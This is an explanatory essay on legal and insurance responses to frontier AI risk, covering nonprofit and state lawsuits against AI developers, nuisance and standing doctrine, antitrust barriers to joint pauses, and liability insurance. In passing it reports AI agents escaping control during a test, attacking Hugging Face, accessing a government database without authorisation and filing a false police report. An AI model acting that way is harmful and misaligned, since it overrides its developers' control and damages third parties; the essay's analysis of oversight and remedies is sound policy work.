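Courts award damages after an accident, so damages are little use when the harm can't be repaired. A court can sometimes act before anyone gets hurt by issuing an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. In 1973, Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sought an injunction against twenty nuclear plants, but they lost because they had not taken part in the hearing on the cooling rules.

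AI developers can't use that defence, because no agency holds such hearings on their models. But critics who go straight to court have no agency findings to rely on, so they must prove the danger to a judge who may know little about AI.

### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin filed the case for them. The suit is impact litigation, in which plaintiffs sue to change an industry's conduct or the law rather than just to compensate one victim.

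Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July attack on Hugging Face, then lists other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits also quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI and say that the defendants are, unfortunately, "not wrong."

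Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
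- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the suit. The other would stop them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. The companies could presumably keep selling their existing models.

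By 13 November no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so a decision on the main questions is unlikely before 2027. Filing the suit did not halt development, and OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 five days later.

### The law the nonprofits rely on

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" lets plaintiffs base a claim on a violation of another law. For example, a factory that breaks a pollution rule may also break the Unfair Competition Law, and a court can order it to stop.

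No California law expressly forbids a company from developing superintelligence or using AI to do AI research. The nonprofits therefore rely on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms health or interferes with the use of property across a community. Their claims about hacking have a stronger legal basis, because breaking into computers is a crime. But California's computer-crime law mostly covers people who act knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

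Plaintiffs can also argue that a practice is unfair even if no other law forbids it. In 1999 the California Supreme Court held that judges can't condemn a practice as unfair if the legislature has permitted it, but that the legislature doesn't permit a practice merely by failing to ban it. The companies could argue that SB 53 permits them to develop frontier models as long as they publish their safety plans. This argument looks weak, since SB 53 requires disclosure and does not approve any model.

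### Do the nonprofits have standing?

Before a court considers the danger, the nonprofits must show that they have standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute. Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge.

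ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the four groups claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with threats from the companies' models. None of the groups alleges that an AI agent robbed it.

California's highest court accepted a similar claim in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened to drop doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff spent at least 200 hours advising doctors and responding to the policy. The court held that the association could sue because this time was worth money. However, a group can sue on this basis only if it had a genuine mission before the dispute and the practice threatens that mission, and it can't count the costs of preparing the lawsuit.

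Public Citizen has campaigned for consumers since 1971, so it should easily show an existing mission. The Alliance for Secure AI may find it harder to show that it diverted resources, because it normally works on AI risk. Each group will need records showing which staff stopped which work, and which company's conduct caused them to stop.

The federal courts are much stricter:

| Case | What the plaintiffs feared or suffered | What the US Supreme Court held |
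|---|---|---|
| *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) | Lawyers, journalists and campaigners feared secret surveillance and spent money to avoid it | The harm must be "certainly impending"; spending money on a feared harm does not create standing |
| *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) | A credit bureau wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals | Only the 1,853 whose reports went to other businesses could seek damages |
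| *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) | Anti-abortion doctors and groups opposed looser rules on an abortion pill and spent money fighting them | A group cannot "spend its way into standing" |

In *TransUnion*, the Court accepted that a serious and imminent risk of harm can justify an injunction even if it can't justify damages, so some suits to prevent harm remain possible. But the nonprofits' argument about diverted resources would probably fail in federal court because of the 2024 ruling.

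State courts don't have to follow these federal limits, which is a good reason to sue in San Francisco. The companies could try to move the case to federal court. If a federal judge found that the nonprofits lacked federal standing, the judge would generally have to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it.

The order the nonprofits want is also a poor match for their injury. They spent money responding to existing models, but they want to stop the companies from building better ones. A judge who accepts that escaped agents cost Public Citizen money could order the companies to contain their agents without halting development.

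### What the states want

State attorneys general can enforce consumer-protection and nuisance laws without showing that they lost money. Several have sued OpenAI, and their requests on model development are mostly narrower than the nonprofits'.

| Suit | Defendant | What the plaintiffs want on model development |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, November | Five developers | No system more capable than the company's best on 12 November; no research led by AI into such systems |
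| Florida, June, with a request in September | OpenAI and Sam Altman | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight states, October | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values |
| California, November | OpenAI | An end to unsafe testing practices |

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June in a state court in Highlands County. The complaint has ten counts, including negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit was mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users. The state asked the court to declare OpenAI's marketing and sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance and to restrict the company's use of children's data, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

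On 28 September Florida asked for much more, an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said afterwards that the company had paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI had begun the pause on 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet, so Florida's request eight days later did not cause it. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

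The eight states sued in different courts in October, also mainly over harm to users. Their condition for self-improving models could amount to a ban if a judge read "ensure" literally, because no test can yet show that a model is aligned with human values, and people disagree about what those values are. If the judge accepted reasonable efforts, OpenAI might already meet the condition.

The remedy matches the harm most closely in California's suit. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards from experimental models and then testing them in an insecure environment without proper oversight. The state can prove that an attack followed, and it wants OpenAI to test more safely rather than stop developing models.

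The state also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would total only $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted a misleading statement once for every customer who received it, as courts can do. The order to change its testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalty.

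After California sued OpenAI, a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state had singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This objection is a weak defence against an order to secure its tests, since other companies' carelessness would not excuse its own. It is a better argument against a freeze, which could let a rival take OpenAI's lead. The nonprofits partly avoid this problem by suing five developers, though the order they seek would not bind Chinese companies.

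### Can nuisance law cover AI?

California's nuisance law is among the most favourable in the country for this kind of suit. In 2000 Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint, which can damage children's brains, and cities and other counties later joined. A judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to make homes safe. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the finding of nuisance but limited it to homes built before 1951. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

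The local governments won because they proved that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. This resembles the allegation that AI companies deploy systems they believe to be dangerous. But the paint was already on the walls and children were already ill, so the court made the companies pay to remove an existing hazard and did not have to stop a future product. The settlement came 19 years after the suit was filed. In the meantime, Rhode Island's highest court had rejected a similar claim in 2008.

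Claims over opioid painkillers had mixed results too. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson, but the state's highest court overturned the award in 2021, partly because the company could not control its pills after selling them. In 2022 a federal judge found that the pharmacy chain Walgreens had contributed to a public nuisance in San Francisco by filling suspicious prescriptions. Walgreens later settled for $230 million.

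The Oklahoma court's point about control would help OpenAI's critics more than OpenAI, because the company ran the July test itself and could have stopped it. OpenAI also keeps control of its closed models after release, whereas Meta can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked a court to cap five power companies' carbon emissions and lower the cap each year. The US Supreme Court refused because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency, even though the agency had not yet set any limits. The ruling covered claims under federal nuisance law, so it doesn't directly block suits under state law.

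Congress has given no agency a comparable job for AI, so a judge can't refer the nonprofits to one. If Congress passes a licensing law, the developers will probably argue that state courts should leave capability limits to the new regulator. The law's wording would then matter a great deal, and all three current federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

### How certain must the harm be?

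Courts can stop a nuisance before it causes any injury. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a landfill at Wilsonville and remove the toxic waste it had buried there, even though the state had issued permits for the site. The landfill lay above an abandoned coal mine. Experts testified that the ground could sink and let chemicals escape, and the court found substantial injury highly probable.

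A case about Lake Superior is a closer match, because nobody knew how probable the harm was. The Reserve Mining Company was dumping iron-ore waste containing fibres similar to asbestos into the lake, where cities drew their drinking water. In April 1974 a federal judge ordered the company to stop at once, which closed a plant with about 3,000 workers. An appeals court suspended the order two days later.

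In 1975 the full appeals court found that the evidence did not show the fibres in the water would probably cause cancer. It still required the company to stop dumping, because there was a reasonable medical basis for concern. The court gave the company time to build a disposal site on land, and the dumping stopped in 1980.

A judge in an AI case could likewise order better containment by a deadline without shutting down development. But the Lake Superior court applied a water-pollution statute that covered discharges "endangering" health. The nonprofits can rely only on general nuisance and unfair-competition laws, so they may need to prove a higher probability of harm.

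The nearest precedent for the most extreme danger is unhelpful. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Europe, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010, in part because the men had shown no credible threat of harm.

The physicists running the collider had published detailed reasons to think it was safe. Several heads of AI companies, by contrast, say there is a serious chance of disaster, so a judge could not easily dismiss the fear as fringe. But Dario Amodei's estimate of 25 percent doesn't show that the next model will cause a disaster, which is closer to what a court needs to know before banning it.

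If the nonprofits want an order before trial, a California judge will weigh how likely they are to win and which side a wrong decision would hurt more in the meantime. The nonprofits would also normally have to post a bond to cover the companies' losses if the order was wrong. A bond equal to even 1 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be $170 million. State governments don't have to post a bond, so Florida and California are better placed to seek an early order.

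### Could a judge enforce a limit on capability?

A court order has to be clear enough for a company to know when it is in breach. A limit such as "more capable than the best system on 12 November" is hard to apply because a new model can be better at some tasks and worse at others. If a developer's best model scores 80 on a programming test and 60 on a biology test, and a new one scores 85 and 55, it is unclear which is more capable. A developer can also make an existing model more capable without changing its weights, by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

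Scores are also imprecise. METR's time-horizon estimates have such wide ranges that the test may not reliably detect when one model is twice as capable as another.

The starting point is also uncertain. If "best system" includes models a company uses internally, outsiders may not know which model sets the limit. OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra internally before releasing it, so the company could argue that the model was already part of its starting point on 12 November.

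A judge could instead limit the computing power used in training. Records would make this limit easier to check, but better methods could produce a stronger model within it. The ban on research led by AI has a similar gap. If a model proposes 500 experiments and an engineer approves each one after a glance, lawyers could argue for months about whether the human or the AI directed the work.

California courts can decline to hear an unfair-competition claim that would make them manage a complicated industry. In 2007 an appeals court did this in a case about nursing home staffing, partly because the trial judge would have had to monitor every home's compliance. A limit on AI capability would be harder to monitor, because capability is much harder to measure than nursing hours.

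But courts can get help with technical supervision. Under the 2002 settlement of the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, three software experts could inspect the company's source code and question its staff. A similar panel could check that AI developers isolate agents in tests, keep monitors running and investigate alerts. It wouldn't have to rank models by capability, which makes orders like California's much more practical than a freeze. It would also get access that outside evaluators now have to negotiate with the companies.

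In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the blogger Hetzscholdt (2026) similarly finds the nonprofits' evidence of real safety problems substantial but their case for this particular injunction much harder to make. Hetzscholdt adds that people can't fully predict how drugs or financial markets will behave, yet governments allow both under controls. The nonprofits can reply that drugs need approval before sale, while no agency approves AI models.

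### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

If courts won't impose a freeze, the developers might agree on one. Some of their chief executives have said they support slowing down. But another lawsuit, which CBS News reported and Bot Mutiny describes briefly, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two bakeries agree to bake less bread, customers pay more, and courts usually condemn the deal without asking whether the bakers meant well. An agreement by AI companies to delay their next models could look much the same, since customers would keep paying for older products while the companies saved money on development.

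Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's rule that banned members from bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that defended an agreement to pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

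Informal government approval doesn't solve this either. In 1940 the Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise prices, though they argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. Developers therefore can't assume that informal support from the White House would protect an agreement to slow down.

Companies still have several legal ways to show restraint:

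- One company can pause alone, as OpenAI did in September.
- Competitors can jointly ask Congress for a law that limits all of them.
- They can develop common safety tests, which courts judge more leniently, as long as the tests don't become a way to cut output or exclude rivals.
- They can ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer doesn't stop private suits.

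To win, the plaintiffs in the new case will have to prove an agreement. Four companies that each slow down because they separately fear an accident have not broken the Sherman Act. But a company that loses can owe three times the damages, so even a weak suit may discourage developers from discussing a pause.

An injunction against all five developers would avoid this problem, because a company that obeys a court order isn't conspiring with its rivals. A private settlement with the nonprofits would be riskier. If all five agreed to the same freeze to end the case, a customer could challenge the settlement as an illegal agreement. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting safety pauses that a public agency has individually approved.

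### What experts could add

The companies' own statements will probably count as evidence against them, because courts generally admit what a party's authorised leaders have said. The nonprofits can therefore prove without an expert that the companies have warned of danger, but they need experts to show how the danger arises and what would reduce it.

California judges must exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation. The state's highest court confirmed this in 2012, when it barred an expert from predicting that a small dental company would have become a world leader. An AI researcher's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction could face the same objection. It should be much easier to admit evidence about what agents did in July, which warnings OpenAI missed and what better monitoring would have cost.

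The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack could explain how the agents communicated and why existing controls failed. An outside evaluator could also testify about private material, because a court can generally compel evidence despite the evaluator's contract with a developer. The judge may seal sensitive parts. Many of the best-qualified witnesses have worked for the defendants or depend on them for access, and opposing lawyers will ask about this.

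A court can also appoint its own expert, as in the Lake Superior case, where judges relied heavily on the pathologist Arnold Brown. He thought the fibres were a cause for concern but would not predict how many people would fall ill. His honesty about the uncertainty probably made him more useful to the judges, and his evidence supported a gradual remedy.

Experts could help most by drafting an order that a court can enforce. A judge can apply a rule such as "Don't let a test run continue after an unexplained alert." If the nonprofits' experts can't offer an equally clear rule for capability, the judge will have a good reason to refuse the freeze.

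### What a losing case could do

A lawsuit can delay a technology and bring closer scrutiny without stopping it. In 1984 the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin and several environmental groups persuaded a federal judge to block the first planned outdoor release of genetically engineered bacteria, which scientists had designed to protect crops from frost. The judge ruled that the National Institutes of Health had approved the experiment without properly reviewing its environmental effects. The test went ahead in 1987, after more review. Rifkin could win this delay because the experiment needed a federal agency's approval, but frontier AI has no such approval to challenge.

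The nonprofits could use discovery to get information from the companies, but only if their case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed. California has already shown how much official questioning can reveal. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told the state's attorney general about more than 80 losses of control, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. The state still complains that OpenAI has mostly given it public information and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

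A loss could also do damage. Developers would quote any ruling that called future AI harm speculative, even if the judge had decided only that the nonprofits were the wrong plaintiffs. A higher court might use the case to narrow the 2023 ruling on diverted resources, which would hurt groups that have nothing to do with AI. The case would also use up money and staff time that small nonprofits could have spent on the federal bills.

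The legal damage from a loss would depend on how far the case went. A trial judge's decision in California doesn't bind other courts, but a published appeals decision binds trial courts across the state. If the nonprofits lose early, they may do better to seek a narrower order on containment than to pursue the freeze on appeal.

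## Can insurers make frontier AI safer?

A judge needs proof of danger before ordering a company to change how it works, but an insurer needs no such proof to refuse the company a policy. Many businesses can't operate without insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates this with oil tankers. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and most of the world's tankers stopped carrying it because nearly all major oil ports admit only insured ships.

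### How an insurer acts like a regulator

Suppose a $10 million factory has a 1 percent chance of burning down each year. Its insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year on average, so it charges a little more than that. An inspector finds that sprinklers would cut the chance to 0.4 percent. The insurer can then take $60,000 off the price, make sprinklers a condition of the policy, or refuse to cover the factory without them. If sprinklers cost $30,000 a year, the owner will probably install them even if no law requires it.

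Insurers also write rules for whole industries. In 1896 fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, and most American states and cities have since turned its model codes into law.

But insurance can make people less careful, because someone else will pay for an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. If the insurer can't tell whether a building's sprinklers work, it has to charge careful and careless owners the same price, and owners gain little by maintaining them.

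*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that insurers can still reduce harm where companies already have too little reason to be careful. For example, fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole street benefits more than the owner does. Trout thinks AI developers have too little reason to be careful because they are racing one another, their rivals benefit from their safety research, and none could pay for a large enough disaster. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, but finished the research before joining and without its funding.

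### Has insurance reduced harm elsewhere?

Trout's main examples are factories and cars. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for airbags, and deaths per mile driven fell by 90 percent over the twentieth century. But machines, roads and traffic laws also improved, so it is unclear from these trends how much of the gain came from insurers.

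Studies that try to isolate the effect of insurance on safety have had mixed results. In 1989 the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that American workplace death rates would be at least a fifth higher without compulsory injury insurance. But Price Fishback found in 1987 that after states introduced the same kind of scheme, deaths rose in coal mines, where miners worked scattered underground and supervisors rarely saw them. In 2004 Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that compulsory car insurance led to more road deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care.

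Insurance against hacking is the closest precedent for insuring AI. In a 2025 study, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that it had largely failed to improve security. According to CSIS's summary, insurers competed on price and coverage, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped fund more attacks. Trout adds that some insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. More recently, insurers have begun scanning customers' systems continuously and requiring basic protections such as multi-factor authentication.

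Insurance therefore seems to work best when the insurer can see what its customer is doing. Insurers of frontier AI, like other outsiders, have trouble seeing this. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

### Price-Anderson and nuclear power

Nuclear power shows what can happen when an accident might cost more than any insurer could pay. In 1957 private insurers offered at most $60 million of cover per plant, and utilities would not build reactors without more protection. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which at first added $500 million of government money. It later replaced most of the government's share with a pool that the industry funds. The system now works in three steps:

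1. The owner of a large reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all American reactors share the bill. Each pays up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of about $25 million.
3. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability there. If the damage is greater, Congress has promised only to consider what else to do.

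In return, victims of a serious accident don't have to prove that the owner was negligent. The pool also gives owners a reason to watch each other, since an accident at a rival's plant could cost a company with ten reactors about $1.7 billion.

Critics have long argued that the cap weakens the incentive for safety. An environmental group and people living near two planned plants in the Carolinas sued, and in 1977 a federal judge struck down the cap, partly because he thought it encouraged carelessness. The US Supreme Court reversed the ruling a year later, reasoning that the licensing rules still applied in full and that a utility would suffer heavily from an accident at its own plant.

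Critics also call the cap a subsidy, because owners don't pay to insure the damage above it. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year, while a 1990 academic estimate put it above $20 million. The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at nearly $200 billion, more than ten times the American cap.

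Trout gives insurers some of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants, because insurers inspect and rate the plants. Government inspectors were doing similar work, so the insurers' share of the credit is hard to determine. The insurers' prices are better evidence of their value. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which fits the timing of Three Mile Island much better than the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for core melts does. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same events, but the insurers, who had money at stake, seem to have judged the danger more realistically.

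The Supreme Court's two reasons for accepting the cap don't apply well to AI. American developers don't need a licence, and a developer whose model wrecks someone else's systems still has its weights and data centres afterwards. If Congress copied the cap without the licensing, it would probably weaken the incentive for safety more than Price-Anderson did.

### Insurers and businesses that use AI

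Most businesses carry a general liability policy, which pays if they injure someone or damage property. Older policies usually don't mention AI, so they may cover harm from it by default, which insurers call "silent" cover. According to Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the AIUC-led July 2026 report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* found that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. Insurers have mostly not charged for this risk.

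Many now want the option to remove it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made three exclusions available. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives its parent company's description of them:

| Form | Part of the policy | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
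| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

An insurer must file an AI exclusion with state regulators before using it. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have done so, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests by April 2026. W.R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose cover for a claim because the plaintiff wrongly blamed AI.

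Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but doesn't require it to. AIG has filed one but has no current plans to use it. In July a lawyer told Jergler that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would apply the new forms. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the forms were spreading through general liability and professional policies.

CSIS describes insurers' exclusion of AI risks from coverage as regulation "by withdrawal". An exclusion leaves a business to pay for its own mistakes, which gives it some incentive to be careful. But the business gets no guidance on what to fix, and a small company may be unable to pay its victims.

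Specialist insurers offer more guidance. Since 2018 Munich Re has sold policies that pay if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers false answers and poor performance, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC covers up to $50 million, but only for customers that meet its own safety standard, AIUC-1, with outside tests every three months. Some of these policies exclude the most common case, a company that just uses a service such as ChatGPT. AXA XL's, for example, covers only companies that develop or run their own generative models.

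*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type, with different insurers covering different risks, such as false answers or losses from deepfakes. The study relied on public materials, including marketing, so it probably overstates what insurers would pay in a dispute.

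People still disagree about how serious the gaps are. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about uninsurable AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a separate market is growing. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry see the warnings as part of a campaign to sell new policies.

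### What cover the developers hold

Developers have little insurance compared with what they could owe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone cost five times as much, and the company's insurance did not cover all of it, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

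Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic incident (Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company thinks the whole insurance industry might lack the money or expertise to cover one.

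OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by its only customer. Google, Meta and Microsoft already use captives for some risks. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it is a poor safety inspector because it answers to the company it would inspect.

Developers also limit what they owe to business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, though it separately promises to cover some copyright claims. A hospital that pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses a $5 million lawsuit over the model's advice could generally recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. If the hospital's own insurer has excluded AI, the hospital pays the rest. The cap doesn't apply to other people the model harms, because they never agreed to it.

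These small sums give insurers little power over the developers themselves. Anthropic spends $300 million in less than two days, so a developer of its size could probably keep operating if it lost a policy worth that much.

### When one fault triggers every claim

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Insurers call these correlated losses.

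Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies to businesses that use AI, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million loss. On average 100 businesses make a claim, so the insurer expects to pay $100 million. What it can safely promise depends on how far the total strays from that average in a typical year, which statisticians measure with the standard deviation. For *n* policies, each with probability *p* of a loss *L*, and a correlation ρ between any two of them, it is:

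L × √( n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) ρ] )

| How the losses are related | Expected total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | $100 million | About $10 million |
| Slightly linked (ρ = 0.01) | $100 million | About $100 million |
| One shared fault triggers them all (ρ = 1) | $100 million | About $1 billion |

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. If the losses are independent, an insurer with $130 million will run short less than once in 500 years. If all the businesses use the same model and one fault hits them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the remaining year. Selling more policies doesn't help, because each one adds to the same loss. Even a correlation of 0.01 between businesses' losses, which would be hard to detect in a few years of claims,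 makes the standard deviation of the total ten times as large as it would be if the losses were independent.

A shared fault also raises the price of insurance. Suppose investors want 8 percent a year on money the insurer holds in reserve. If losses are independent, the reserve adds about $240 per policy to an average loss of $10,000. With one shared fault, the insurer needs nearly $10 billion in reserve, and the price per policy rises to about $89,000. Few businesses would pay that to insure against an average loss of $10,000.

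Real losses would fall between these extremes, since businesses use different models for different tasks. But a handful of developers supply most of the leading models, and Leung and colleagues consider a failure in a shared model the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, judged that generative AI fails three of nine traditional tests of an insurable risk, including the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's ability to see what the customer is doing.

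### Mandatory cover, a mutual or a federal backstop

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear reactor owners must. This could work much like a licence, because a developer that no insurer would accept could not operate. The right amount of coverage is hard to choose. Requiring $300 million would change little for OpenAI, which reportedly has that much coverage, while a $10 billion requirement might be impossible to meet and would then amount to a ban on frontier development. Insurers would also decide who may build AI, and they would not have to hold public hearings or consider anyone's losses but their own.

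Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would want strict inspections. Nuclear utilities have a mutual that insures damage to their own plants. Trout suggests that if AI developers refused to form one, the government could make cover compulsory and have insurers provide it through a joint pool.

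A mutual with about five members would spread risk much less than one with dozens, and a single disaster could still bankrupt it. The members would have to let inspectors see secrets their rivals want, and they might agree on easy standards. American law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, but not if they organise a boycott, so the mutual could not arbitrarily shut out a new competitor.

A third proposal would have the government pay for the largest losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* outlines an AI version of Price-Anderson, with about $500 million of private cover, an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and federal money above that. It predicts that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Its 37 co-authors include staff of insurers and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both industries would benefit if taxpayers took on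 the worst risks.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop but wait for better data before starting it. It argues that if the optimists are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. This overlooks moral hazard, since developers may take more risks as soon as they know the government will pay. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely to avoid disputes like the one after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, when the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to losses of about $1.4 billion.

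Price-Anderson covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses that have little else in common, so it would be harder to decide which losses count and who should contribute. A backstop that covered only the developers' own liability would be simpler, but it would leave out many of the businesses that use their models.

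### What critics can offer insurers

Outside watchdogs can supply two things that insurers need, and the first is a good safety standard. Fortune (2025) reported that staff from Anthropic and METR were already among AIUC's founders. Other critics could propose specific conditions for cover, such as isolating agents during tests and stopping a test after an unexplained alert. They could also try to break systems that have passed AIUC-1. AIUC has a reason to keep its standard easy enough to attract customers, but it loses money if certified agents cause expensive accidents, so it should want to hear about weaknesses.

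Insurers also need records of what goes wrong and what it costs. CSIS proposes a national database modelled on one for aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers confidentially send the aviation database tens of thousands of reports a year, many about near misses. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safer, also want standardised incident data but would make reporting compulsory. A watchdog could start a smaller version now from court filings and company disclosures, recording the model, cause and cost of each incident.

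CSIS's proposal would shield incident reports from freedom-of-information requests and from discovery in lawsuits. That would encourage companies to report, but it could also hide evidence that critics and injured people need. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the facts of each serious incident while keeping the company's own analysis confidential.

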